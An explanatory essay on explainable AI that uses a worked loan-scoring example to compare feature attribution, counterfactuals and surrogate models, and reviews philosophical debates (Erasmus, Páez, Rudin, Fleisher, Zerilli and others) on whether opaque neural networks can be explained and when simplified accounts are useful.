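# Whether explanations of AI systems are always possible and when they are useful

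## What explaining a model's decision involves

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of research that tries to explain to people why an AI system produced a given output. The demand comes mostly from settings where the output can have serious consequences, such as when models score loan applications, mark medical scans as suspicious, or estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, traces the problem back to the 1980s and finds that researchers agree on little, including how to solve it. They disagree about what an explanation is, whether every output has one, and how much it helps the person who receives it.

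### From inputs to an output

Supervised learning produces most of the models in question. Räz (2024) describes its parts in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*. Developers collect past cases for which they have both the input and the right answer, such as photographs of animals with their names, or loan applications with a record of who repaid. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A training procedure adjusts these numbers until the formula's answers come close to the recorded ones, and the developers then check the result on cases they held back. Nobody writes the model's decision rule by hand. After training, the model uses the formula to calculate an answer for each new input.

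The formula can be very short. Suppose a lender scores applicants like this:

score = 2 × income − 3 × missed payments − debt

Income and debt are in tens of thousands, and the lender approves anyone who scores 4 or more. An applicant with an income of 30,000, one missed payment and a debt of 10,000 scores 6 − 3 − 1 = 2, so the lender refuses. The example is invented, but some real credit models have been similar. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) reports that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trained its models with logistic regression, which also adds up weighted inputs, and cited interpretability as a reason.

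A neural network does the same kind of multiplying and adding, but in layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its own parameters, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear step to the sums, such as setting everything below a threshold to zero. In a language model, the inputs are words. According to Mint's *The search for consciousness inside LLMs*, software cuts the user's text into chunks (tokens) and converts them to numbers, the numbers pass through the layers, and the last layer produces one new token. The process then repeats for the next token.

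All of this arithmetic can be public. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the complete weights of its Kimi K3 model, which developers anywhere could download (Mo and Wu, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases world's largest open-weight model by parameter count*). The model has 2.8 trillion weights, and someone reading one per second, day and night, would need nearly 89,000 years to read them all. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion as active at a time, and reading that many would take about 3,300 years. Even then, the reader would not have followed what the numbers do together.

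*On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard, 2024) examines why access to a model's workings lets people understand the loan formula but not a neural network. It takes a model that people find easy to follow, such as a small decision tree (a flowchart of if-then questions), adds a single property of neural networks, and considers whether the model becomes impossible to follow. Continuous values do not make it so. Neither do non-linear steps, since people cope with the thresholds in simple tax systems. Internal variables with no ready-made meaning are tolerable in small numbers. Size alone is enough to make a model impossible to follow, because nobody can follow a tree with a million nested conditions, however simple each one is. Søgaard does not prove that size is the only source of the difficulty, but found no example in the literature of a small model that experts could not follow.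 Explaining how the parameters got their values is a separate problem, and the order in which training used the examples can make this hard even for a two-parameter network.

A model is opaque, or a black box, if no person can follow how it gets from input to output, even with full access to its parameters. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches each output. Under Lipton's strict test, someone must be able to take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A model's type doesn't determine whether it passes, since a very long list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also counts proprietary models as black boxes, but secrecy is a different problem. If the lender above kept its formula secret,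 it could solve that problem by publishing it. The degree of opacity in neural networks is in dispute, and Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* covers a recent argument that much of it comes from bad tools.

### What people want to know when they ask why

Räz borrows an example from philosophy, the question of why Adam ate the apple. If the stress is on "Adam", a good answer might be that nobody else was around, but if it is on "the apple", the answer might be that Adam was on a diet and the alternative was pie. The refused applicant's "why?" can also be understood in different ways that need different answers.

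In its plainest sense, the applicant's question is why the model produced this score. A full answer would in principle include everything that led to it: the applicant's data, the model's weights, the data used to train it, and even the decision to use a model. Which data the lender entered is a small part of that answer, but it can matter most, because a missed payment in the data may belong to someone else with the same name.

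Often, though, the applicant has a narrower question, which is why the lender refused the application rather than approving it. Then only the differences between the two outcomes are relevant, and the applicant may care only about approvals within reach, such as those for people in similar circumstances. Räz points out that this narrower question holds the model fixed and concerns how the applicant should have been different, when it may be better to ask why the lender uses this model rather than another.

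A developer or an auditor is more likely to ask how the model works in general. An explanation of the model's behaviour as a whole is called global, and an explanation of one output is called local. A complete global explanation covers the local ones. For example, anyone who has the loan formula can work out the result for any applicant, along with every what-if. Räz therefore holds that a global explanation makes separate what-ifs superfluous. People use them because a global explanation of a complex model is usually unavailable.

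Another question is whether the decision was justified, which is probably what an angry applicant has in mind. The formula fully explains the refusal, but it does not settle whether three points is a fair penalty for one missed payment, or whether the lender should score people this way at all. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* that a system's being explainable does not make its use justifiable.

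Some questions that seem to be about a model's decision are about the world its data came from. Karimi's example is someone who asks why most successful applicants are men. A list of weights will not answer that question.

### The main kinds of explanation

Lipton groups the methods under two questions, "how does the model work?" and "what else can the model tell me?" People who ask the first question tend to want a model that is interpretable from the start, such as a short list of rules, a small decision tree or a sum with a few terms. Such a model needs no separate explanation. Rudin notes that people can hold only about seven things in mind at once, which is why interpretable models for tabular data usually use only a few inputs.

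Post hoc explanation addresses the second question by using a separate method to explain the model after training. Feature attribution, the most familiar kind, gives each input (or "feature") a number for its share in the output. The best-known method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted from a rule in game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. SHAP starts from the model's average output, adds the applicant's actual inputs one at a time, measures how much each one changes the expected output, and averages these changes over every possible order of the inputs.

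A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed it in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) as a way to give people useful information without describing the inside of the model. In their example, a person who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 would have got it with an income of £45,000.

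A surrogate model is a simple model that people build to imitate a complex one and study in its place, either for all inputs or only for those similar to a particular input. Rudin objects that a surrogate can match the complex model's outputs without reaching them the same way. Suppose a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate could match the model's predictions rather well using a rule about race, which the model never used. The surrogate would not be faithful, meaning that it would not accurately describe how the model produced its output.

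Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a neural network's internal parts and activity to work out what procedure it has learned. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) contrasts this search for causes with the surface-level attributions common elsewhere in the field. Karimi thinks mechanistic interpretability succeeds at tracing exact causes within a network but produces far too many low-level parts for a person to take in, so researchers must group them into larger, meaningful units.

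### One refusal, several true explanations

The loan formula is simple enough to be its own explanation. This makes it a convenient example for trying the other kinds of explanation, because anyone can check the results.

Attribution needs a baseline to compare the applicant with. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 4, half a missed payment and a debt of 1, which gives a score of 8 − 1.5 − 1 = 5.5. For a weighted sum like this one, if we treat the inputs as independent, Lundberg and Lee's method attributes to each input its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average.

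| Input | Weight | Applicant | Average | Attribution | Single change to the input | New score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | +2 | 3 | 4 | −2 | rises to 4 | 4, approved |
| Missed payments | −3 | 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 | falls to 0 | 5, approved |
| Debt | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | falls to 0 | 3, refused |

The attributions add up to −3.5, the difference between the applicant's score of 2 and the average score of 5.5. The formula does use debt, but debt's attribution is zero because this applicant has an average amount of it.

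The numbers also depend on the reference point. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, stress that every attribution has one, whether or not anyone states it. The population average and a row of zeros are both common choices. Measured against zeros, the same applicant gets +6 for income, −3 for the missed payment and −1 for debt. Income was the main factor against the applicant and is now the only one in their favour, although both sets of figures are correct.

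The last two columns show the counterfactuals. An income of 40,000 or a clean payment record would have brought approval, but clearing the debt would not. Changes can also be combined, and an income of 35,000 with no debt comes to exactly 4. Wachter and colleagues expected decisions to have several counterfactuals, and thought that giving a person several would often be more helpful than giving only the smallest change.

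The two methods seem to rank the factors differently. Attribution puts income first, at −2 against −1.5 for the missed payment. But removing the missed payment would add three points to the score, while raising income to the average would add only two. This is because attribution compares the applicant with the average, which is half a missed payment, so it counts only half the effect of a clean record.

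The answers also differ in how the applicant can use them. Wachter and colleagues list three things a person may want from an explanation, which are to understand the decision, to contest it, or to get a different result next time. The income figure gives the applicant a target. A missed payment can't be undone, but if the record of it is wrong, the counterfactual shows that the lender would have approved the loan without the error, which is a strong ground for a complaint. The result for debt is a warning against using savings to pay it off. Each answer holds only if everything else stays the same. If the applicant reached 40,000 by taking a job that required a car, and borrowed another 10,000 to buy it, the score would be 8 − 3 − 2 = 3 and the lender would refuse again.

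### Existing, being able to state it, and helping

The exact meaning of "explainable" matters for a decision made by Kimi K3, though it hardly matters for one made by a one-line formula. For Kimi K3, three questions need separate answers.

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation of a model's output exists. Søgaard observes that the computations inside a neural network are overwhelming but all explicit, so a complete record is available for any output. Mattioli and colleagues allow that the full model together with its training data might be a complete explanation. Räz denies that an output's entire history is an explanation, because nobody could grasp it. The answer depends on what counts as an explanation, and philosophers have several theories of that.

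It is disputed whether anyone can state a complete account of a model's decision, but even if someone could, it would mean nothing to a human reader. Mattioli and colleagues conclude that any account people can understand has to leave things out and is therefore only approximately correct. There is also disagreement about whether such an approximation counts as an explanation, and about how much of a large network researchers can describe without approximating.

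An explanation is informative if the recipient learns something about the model from it that the output alone did not show. A lender could tell the refused applicant that the score was below the threshold. This would be true and clear, but an applicant who already knew that the lender approves on the score alone would learn nothing from it. The attribution table is informative, but it may not help the applicant. Someone who saw only the zero beside debt might borrow another 10,000 before applying again and lose another point.

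## The view that every decision can be explained

Some philosophers hold that every output of a neural network has an explanation, however large the network, and that researchers can already state it. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) give the most developed defence of this view in *What is Interpretability?* They write mostly about medical AI, where people often assume that more accurate models are harder to explain, because accuracy on hard problems takes complexity. Many also think that people need an explanation of a model to judge whether to trust it. If both ideas are right, the more accurate a model is, the harder it is to judge whether to trust it. Erasmus and colleagues find this odd, since accuracy ought to count in a model's favour. They blame the word "explainable", which AI researchers keep redefining even though philosophers of science have been developing theories of explanation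 since the 1940s. The paper applies four of those theories to neural networks.

### Four theories of explanation

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out the deductive-nomological theory in 1948 ("nomological" means roughly "lawful"). They held that an explanation is an argument. Its premises are general laws and particular facts, and its conclusion is the event that someone wants explained:

L1, L2, …, Ln (general laws)

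C1, C2, …, Cn (particular facts)

therefore E (the event)

On Hempel's theory, an argument explains an event if the event follows logically from the premises, the premises are all true, and the argument needs at least one law among them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of an astronomer who uses Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and their present positions and velocities to deduce where Mars will be later. For Hempel, this deduction explains why Mars is there, because anyone who knew the same laws and facts should have expected it.

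Hempel added inductive-statistical explanation for laws that give only probabilities. If most people with a streptococcus infection recover after taking penicillin, and Jones had the infection and took penicillin, these facts explain Jones's recovery by showing that it was probable. Hempel required the probability to be high, so if fewer than half of such patients recovered, the penicillin would not explain Jones's recovery.

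Under Wesley Salmon's causal-mechanical theory, from 1984, explaining an event means tracing the physical processes that led to it and the points where they interacted. Noise cancellation, for example, happens because one sound wave meets another with its peaks and troughs reversed. Salmon recognised a causal process by its ability to carry a mark. A scuffed baseball stays scuffed as it travels, whereas a distortion in a moving shadow disappears unless someone maintains it.

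The new mechanists explain a phenomenon by identifying the parts that produce it and what each part does, leaving no gaps in the explanation. Their examples often come from biology. An explanation of how cells make protein, for example, starts with messenger RNA binding to a ribosome and ends with the ribosome releasing the finished protein.

None of these theories limits the size of an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that making an explanation more complex does not make the thing it explains any less explainable, which they call the "indefeasibility thesis". Suppose a steel ball rolls across a table because a magnet attracts it. A physicist could add the starting distance, the friction and the equations for the magnetic force. The account becomes harder to understand, but the movement still follows from true laws and facts, so it is still a deductive-nomological explanation.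 Likewise, adding causes to a causal explanation or parts to a mechanistic one does not change what kind of explanation it is. Erasmus and colleagues grant that complexity can make an explanation worse, and even bad.

The statistical theory fits the thesis least well. An extra fact, such as Jones having a resistant strain, could lower the probability of recovery below half, and by Hempel's rule there would then be no explanation. Erasmus and colleagues reply that the reasoning is still of the same kind, only less successful. They could also have replied that the explanation fails because of what the new fact is, not because there are more facts.

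### A mammogram explained in full

Their test case is an 18-layer network that grades the density of breast tissue, a risk factor for cancer, from mammograms. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Massachusetts General Hospital trained it on 41,479 images and tested it on another 8,977. On the test images, it agreed with radiologists 77% of the time when there were four grades to choose from and 87% when there were only two, dense and non-dense. When the hospital used it in its clinic, the figures were 90% and 94%.

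Suppose the network grades one woman's mammogram as dense. Erasmus and colleagues would give a deductive-nomological explanation by listing the network's architecture, every weight, every connection, and the value of each pixel in the image. They would add the rule that the network assigns an image to the class with the highest probability. The grade then follows by arithmetic. The weights and the rule serve as the laws, and the pixel values serve as the particular facts.

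The lender's formula from earlier fits the same schema. The formula and the pass mark of 4 serve as the law, and the applicant's income, missed payment and debt are the facts. The refusal follows from the two together. This explanation takes two lines and the one for the mammogram would fill many volumes, but on Hempel's theory they are of the same kind.

The causal and mechanist versions redescribe that calculation as signals passing from one unit of the network to the next. Erasmus and colleagues see no need to describe the chip's circuits as well, because scientists in any discipline end a mechanism at the level they treat as basic. The statistical version uses the training procedure and the data to explain why the network agrees with radiologists so often, but it does not explain any single grade.

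### Explaining and understanding

A radiologist who received the full list would not understand the decision any better. Erasmus and colleagues accept this, but say that the radiologist would still have an explanation. Philosophers who study understanding mostly agree that it requires an explanation plus something else that depends on the person, such as a grasp of that explanation. If so, people can have an explanation that they do not understand, as students often do, and complexity can make a decision harder to understand without making it impossible to explain.

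This is also their answer to pragmatic theories of explanation, whose supporters hold that an account that enlightens nobody is not an explanation. But the answer shows only that someone can consistently separate explanation from understanding. A pragmatist can agree that understanding requires explanation and still think that explanation requires an audience who can follow it.

What people want when they call for explainable AI, on this view, is interpretation. Erasmus and colleagues define this as a process that turns one explanation into another that is easier to understand. (An "interpretable" network in this sense can be as opaque as any other, provided someone can carry out the process.) They classify interpretations in three ways:

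- A partial interpretation gives a new explanation of the same result, while a total one restates the result as well. Someone who learns that a variable *v* stands for white tissue on the scan can replace it throughout, including in the conclusion.
- A local interpretation covers only some of the outputs that the original explanation covered. If a network has learned to return the absolute value of a number, "the output equals the input" is a complete account for positive inputs.
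- An approximate interpretation replaces the network with a surrogate model. An isomorphic one puts the network's own function into a more familiar form.

Decision trees show how hard it is to make an interpretation both accurate and easy to follow. A tree can imitate a neural network to any degree of accuracy, but the trees that imitate useful networks well tend to be very large. Smaller trees are easier to read but less accurate. Erasmus and colleagues set out to remove this trade-off between accuracy and understanding, but they acknowledge that it remains.

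### Trivial or false

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez replies that the claim that opaque models are always explainable is either trivial or false. It is trivial if "explanation" means the causes themselves, known or unknown, because every output has causes. If the word instead means a true description of those causes that someone can offer, Páez argues that the claim is false, because such a description is not always available for deep neural networks. He relies on factivity, the requirement that everything stated in an explanation be true, which Hempel imposed and which Erasmus and colleagues also want to keep.

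Erasmus and colleagues had already rejected the trivial reading, on which explanations are things in the world and networks are explainable just by existing. They consider that reading irrelevant to what people want from explainable AI, and by "explanations" they mean texts. Their view therefore depends on whether someone can produce a true text, and Páez has three main arguments that nobody can.

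Hempel insisted that a law be general. "All members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald" may be true, but it does not explain why any member is bald, because it only sums up a few particular cases. Páez thinks a description of a trained network fails to be a law for the same reason. It is a long list of particular facts about individual weights, in a model built from one set of data for one purpose.

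The list of weights is more general than the sentence about the school board, though. It determines what the network would do with any image, including images nobody has taken yet, whereas we can't infer from the sentence whether a new board member would be bald. Páez relies on this generality earlier in the chapter, when he argues that the four theories cannot explain a model as a whole because a model covers infinitely many pairs of inputs and outputs and so resembles a law of nature more than a single fact. It is hard to see how the same model can also have nothing general about it.

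A statement's narrow scope does not prevent it from explaining something either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, biologists and economists explain things with generalisations that have exceptions or hold only in restricted conditions, and philosophers disagree about whether these are laws. No definition of a law is generally accepted. Páez may well be right that a statement about one particular network is not a law in Hempel's strict sense. It could be rephrased as "any network with these weights gives this output for this image", which is fully general, but it would then be a truth of arithmetic and not of nature. Buijsman's *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* notes that most philosophers who write about explaining these models borrow theories of scientific explanation and leave aside the models' mathematical character. The objection therefore counts more against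 the label "deductive-nomological" than against the idea that the weights and the input account for the output.

**Nobody can relate the inputs to the parameters.** In a weighted sum, each input has its own separate effect. In a neural network, the effect of one input depends on all the others, and Páez concludes that no single lawlike statement can express how the inputs relate to the output. A tiny invented network is enough to test this. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with two intermediate values, a and b, and a final sum:

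a = max(0, income − debt − 1)

b = max(0, 2 × missed payments − income + 2)

score = 3a − b

The same applicant, with an income of 3, one missed payment and a debt of 1, gets a = 1, b = 1 and a score of 2, which is again a refusal. The missed payment lowered this applicant's score by one point. It would have lowered the score by two points at an income of 20,000 and by nothing at an income of 40,000 or more. A missed payment therefore has no fixed effect on the score, as Páez would expect. The non-linear steps make it hard to summarise briefly what each input does, but the refusal can still be deduced from the three equations and the applicant's data. In a network with billions of weights, no person could carry out the deduction by hand, which is the lack of understanding that Erasmus and colleagues concede.

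**Nobody can verify which parameters are in use.** This would be the most damaging of the three arguments, because a text that nobody can check fails the factivity requirement as Páez applies it. He cites the well-known fact that many different parameter settings give a neural network exactly the same outputs. In the small network above, the lender could swap the definitions of a and b and change the last line to 3b − a. The list of parameters would change, but every applicant would get the same score. No set of training examples, however large, could determine which version the lender has. Páez infers that nobody can verify which of the equivalent models produced a given output, and that the true description of the model is "forever inaccessible to human subjects".

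The inference holds for someone who sees only inputs and outputs, such as the refused applicant, but not for the developer, who can read the weights from a file instead of working them out from examples. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) starts from the opposite premise to Páez's, that researchers know a network's weights and architecture exactly, can repeat any experiment perfectly, and can change any internal value as precisely as they like. They still lack an understanding of the system as a whole. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 is in the developer's position. The passage that Páez quotes from a standard deep learning textbook is about what training data can rule out, so it doesn't apply to someone who can read the weights from a file.

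The developer still has to keep good records, because a true account of a past decision requires the version of the model that ran and the exact input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a language model's network only gives a probability for each possible next token, and that software around it then chooses one and may also use other tools. The weights and the prompt explain the probabilities, but if the software chose at random, the explanation must also include the random numbers. A company that kept none of these records might be unable to say afterwards why its system gave a particular answer, but the cause would be poor record-keeping, not the nature of neural networks.

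Páez also considers the other three theories, and his objection to the statistical one succeeds. Someone who already knows that a cat detector is reliable learns nothing from being told that it will probably recognise a cat. He is less convincing on causes. He calls causal talk about networks an analogy because the units pass numbers to each other, not anything physical. But networks run on chips, and a researcher who changes a stored value in an early layer can watch the change carry through to the output, much as the baseball carries its scuff. Páez answers that nobody could match the events in the hardware to the mathematical operations, and that each run may use different physical components. The first claim seems too strong, because engineers design chips so that particular electrical states stand for particular numbers. If the second is right, each run still has a physical explanation,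 though it may not apply to the next run.

### Whether an explanation has to unify

In *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, Prasetya accepts that the thesis holds on all four theories but objects that Erasmus and colleagues left out a fifth, Philip Kitcher's. Kitcher held that scientists explain by deriving many different phenomena from the same few patterns of argument. Newton's followers, for example, could derive the orbits of planets, the paths of projectiles and the rise of the tides from a handful of laws. On this theory, a set of patterns explains more if it covers a wider range of phenomena, contains fewer patterns, and has strict rules about what can fill the blanks in them.

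Complexity matters on Kitcher's account, because an explanation is worse the more premises it needs. The mammogram network does well on strictness, since only pixel values can fill the blanks. But its conclusions are all about breast tissue, and its premises include every weight. Someone could join all the weights into one enormous premise, but Prasetya doubts this would convince anyone. He concludes that networks are not explainable in Kitcher's sense, and that people should ask in what sense AI systems are explainable rather than whether they are.

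Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, agree with that last point and dispute the rest. Kitcher's explanations are deductive arguments, and they say a deductive argument from a less unified set is still an explanation, though a less impressive one. They add that unification is a standard for whole theories, and that AI research meets it to some extent. For example, researchers use gradient descent, a training method, on many different networks, and the 18-layer design behind the mammogram model can also sort photographs into more than 1,000 categories.

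The first reply depends on a lenient reading of Kitcher, on which a derivation counts if it belongs to a set that unifies our beliefs to any degree. Almost any valid derivation would then pass, so unification would no longer be much of a requirement. Gradient descent helps explain how networks come to have weights that work, but that is a different question from why one mammogram was classified as dense. Prasetya is right that the full list of weights lacks something, because a doctor who managed to work through all of it would have learned about only one network and would have to start again with the next.

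### Whether an explanation has to be shorter

Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for something similar when they describe explanations as compressions. Recording the position of an ideal pendulum every second produces a long table of numbers. An equation and the starting conditions reproduce the table and predict later entries, and a person who has the equation understands the motion. Random noise has no shorter description, so there is nothing in it to understand. The compression must also help people understand, because a zip file is shorter than the original but usually no more enlightening.

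A complete record of one mammogram's path through the network compresses nothing, since it is vastly longer than the one-word result. By length alone, the weights are a very good compression, because they replace a table of the network's answers for every possible image, which would be far too long to store. But like the zip file, they don't qualify as an explanation because people can't understand them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view therefore depends mostly on the requirement that people understand the result, which brings it close to the pragmatists' view. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on the concepts and aims of the person who receives it.

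Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network that has learned a general procedure already contains an ideal explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can try to extract. An extracted explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the values the network computes at each layer. They also conjecture that people could understand such explanations, at least for most of the behaviour that matters, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They offer no argument for it and invite others to prove or refute it. If a network relied on concepts that no human could grasp, the explanation inside it would still exist but would be of no use to anyone.

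### Whether the full record is an explanation

Every output of a computer program has a complete causal account, which consists of the code, the weights, the input, any random numbers, and each step from these to the result. The objections above don't change this. Anyone who has kept the code, weights, input and random numbers can run the program again and check that it produces the same output, or change one pixel and see whether the grade changes.

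It is less clear that this record counts as an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most theories leave room for accounts that are true and well supported but merely descriptive, such as the entry for a species in a bird guide. The record does more than such an entry because it contains the causes of the result. Deducing the result from true premises would not have been enough. From the lender's original formula, the score of 2, the missed payment and the debt, anyone can deduce that the applicant's income was 30,000, but the score does not explain the income. Philosophers make the same point about a flagpole, whose height can be deduced from the length of its shadow although the shadow does not explain it. A record that follows the calculation from input to output runs in the right direction, from causes to result.

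Its weakness is that it includes everything, even details that make no difference. In the small network, an applicant with one missed payment and an income of 50,000 gets b = 0, so the weight on b doesn't affect the score, but it is still on the list. Salmon thought irrelevant details "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations". Erasmus and colleagues deny that the complexity of accurate networks is irrelevant in this way. They may be right about a network's behaviour as a whole, but the complexity is often irrelevant to a single output.

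Whether the record counts as an explanation affects what a hospital owes a patient. If it does, the hospital can explain a diagnosis by handing over the network's weights and the pixel values, and a patient who wants something else has to ask for an interpretation. If it doesn't, the hospital owes the patient a much shorter account, which may not be true of what the network did.

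## Whether a simplified account of a complex model explains it

A hospital that wanted to give a patient a short account of a network's diagnosis would probably use a post hoc method, such as a surrogate model or a feature attribution. Rudin argues that for decisions with serious consequences, the hospital should instead replace the network with a model that people can follow.

### The case against explaining opaque models

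Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that reproduces most of what the first one does. If it reproduced everything, it would be equivalent to the first model and easier to follow, so the developers could discard the first model and use the explanation to make the decisions. Rudin writes that "Explanations must be wrong" because having both models is useful only if they differ for some inputs.

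She then points out that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases. People who receive one don't know whether theirs is wrong, so they can't trust it or, in her view, the model. An interpretable model avoids this problem because its explanation is the calculation itself. She suggests banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well.

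The first step works for a surrogate that covers every input, but not for an account of a single output, as an example in Rudin's appendix shows. A lender's model is a list of hundreds of conditions, each sufficient for a refusal. One of them is a recent delinquency combined with a high percentage of delinquent accounts. When an applicant meets this condition, the lender can cite it alone as the explanation. The explanation is true and sufficient for the refusal, even though it describes a tiny part of the model. A short explanation can therefore leave things out without containing anything false, though whether anyone can find such conditions inside a large neural network is a separate question.

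If a surrogate is wrong in a tenth of cases, that is a reason not to trust it in a particular case only if nobody can find out which cases it gets wrong. If "wrong" means only that the two models give different outputs, the lender can find out by running both on the same applicant, and can withhold the explanation when the outputs differ. This check won't catch a surrogate that matches the model's output but uses different inputs, which Rudin considers the more important problem. In her example, ProPublica, an American news organisation, built a linear model of COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in bail and parole decisions. Race mattered in the linear model even after allowing for age and criminal history, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be non-linear, so it may not use race at all.

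*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which she co-wrote, adds the premise that in a high-stakes decision, even one false positive or false negative could be too many. That would rule out a method that fails a tenth of the time, but also every interpretable model in use, since they misclassify people too. A more modest premise is that people can see and challenge an interpretable model's errors. This is a good reason to prefer one when nothing is lost by doing so, but it doesn't make every approximation worthless. The final step, from a bad explanation to a bad model, is weaker still, because a poor explanation doesn't change how the model did in testing.

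### Idealised models in science

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls the general complaint the "rationalization objection". The thought is that post hoc methods produce plausible reasons after the event, which need not be the ones that led to the output. Babic and Cohen (2023) call the results "fool's gold". Fleisher sets out what he takes to be the best version of the argument:

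P1. The explanation model computes a different function from the original model.

P2. It does not match the original model perfectly.

P3. An explanation model of which both are true probably gives no significant understanding of the original.

He accepts P1 and P2 but rejects P3 because it would also count against much of science. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure and volume to its amount and temperature. It treats molecules as taking up almost no space and not attracting each other, though no real molecules are like this. The van der Waals equation adds terms for the interactions and is more accurate, but students who learn the simpler law still understand something about gases. Biologists simplify even more when they explain why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours. They model the behaviour as a repeated game between two bats in an infinite population that reproduces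 asexually.

Fleisher's main example from AI is LIME, a widely used method of feature attribution. To explain a decision on a loan application, LIME makes many altered copies of the application and runs the original model on each. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, giving most importance to the copies closest to the real application. The weights show how much each input mattered. For a photograph, LIME makes the altered copies by greying out patches of the image. In one demonstration, it revealed that a network was using snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies. The weighted sum exposed this fault even though it works nothing like a deep network.

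According to Fleisher, LIME's idealisations help in the same three ways as idealisations in science. They make a model simple enough to follow, mark some factors as unimportant by setting them to zero, and suppress real but distracting influences so that one pattern stands out. The comparison is least convincing for the zeros, because a physicist who sets the forces between molecules to zero knows that the true value is different, while a loan applicant who sees a zero beside "debt" isn't told that it is an idealisation.

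Physicists also know the conditions in which the gas law fails, an advantage Fleisher himself mentions. He admits that explanation methods often disagree about the same decision and that successful uses may be rare at present. His argument defeats P3 as a general rule, but it can't be used to determine whether a particular LIME chart is more like the gas law or more like ProPublica's model.

### Enough to judge a decision

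Zerilli argues in *Explaining machine learning decisions* that an intelligible explanation is often more useful than a complete one for judging whether a decision was justified. Suppose a council bans tall buildings. For residents who want to assess the ban, the two or three considerations that persuaded the majority would be far more useful than scans of the councillors' brains. The brain is at least as hard to follow as a neural network. Zerilli argues that if stated reasons are good enough from a human official, they should normally be good enough from a machine doing the same job.

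He requires an explanation to be brief and to let people predict, at a rate well above chance, what the system will do with new inputs. The second condition excludes invented excuses, since an excuse unconnected to the system's behaviour would predict it badly. An explanation that meets both conditions can be idealised to any degree. He makes exceptions for malfunctions and for cases where the reason is a correlation that nobody understands.

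The surrogate that cites race when the model uses only age and criminal record is a difficult case for him. He grants that it would be somewhat misleading, but still calls it valuable if it predicts the scores accurately, because it picks up a real correlation. Elsewhere, he says an explanation citing someone's Hispanic heritage and a sibling's conviction for union picketing would be enough to mount a legal case against the decision. If the model never used ethnicity, part of the legal case would rest on a mistake. Accurate prediction is therefore not enough when the dispute is about which inputs the model used, as it often is when people suspect discrimination.

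In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez also defends simplified models, though he denies that opaque models can have explanations in the traditional sense. He drops the requirement that an explanation be true, known as factivity, and makes understanding the goal. A subway map gets the distances and tunnel routes wrong, but passengers can use it because it has the right lines, stations and interchanges. The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls such representations "true enough".

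Páez judges whether people understand a system by what they can do with it, such as bringing it into a desired state or saying what would happen if something were different. Someone can know that greenhouse gases are why the planet is warming, but if they have no idea what a huge volcanic eruption would do to temperatures, they do not understand why it is warming.

Páez doesn't think methods like LIME pass this demanding test. A user who changes a few inputs and watches the output gets only rough generalisations from a small number of trials. To answer a what-if question that nobody has tried, the user needs some understanding of how the model works, and Páez recommends surrogate models that aim to provide it. He and Fleisher make the same comparison with science but reach different conclusions about LIME, probably because they expect different things of it. LIME did help developers notice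 the snow, but it would not have let them predict how the network would treat a photograph of a wolf on a beach.

### When a simplification is safe

The lender's small network from earlier provides a test of these ideas. Its score was 3a − b, with a = max(0, income − debt − 1) and b = max(0, 2 × missed payments − income + 2), and the same applicant scored 2 against a pass mark of 4. As long as a and b both stay above zero, the network behaves exactly like this weighted sum:

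score = 4 × income − 3 × debt − 2 × missed payments − 5

A lender could give the applicant this formula as a local explanation. The table compares its answers with the network's.

| Change to the application | Weighted sum | Network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2, refused | 2, refused |
| Income rises to 3.5 | 4, approved | 4, approved |
| Debt falls to 0 | 5, approved | 5, approved |
| Missed payments fall to 0 | 4, approved | 3, refused |

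The formula is exactly right for this applicant's current circumstances and gives sound advice about income and debt, but it is wrong about the missed payment. Because b can't go below zero, a clean record adds only one point to the score. An applicant who relied on the formula might spend months getting a mistaken record corrected and then be refused again. The lender could have prevented this mistake by including the limit on b.

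A simplification is safe if the recipient knows what it leaves out and the omission doesn't matter for what they want to do. Páez takes a similar requirement from Mittelstadt and colleagues, who say that users must know where an approximation is reliable and where it fails. So nobody can call an explanation good without saying what it is for. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) describes the idea of an explanation without a purpose as the field's most important misconception.

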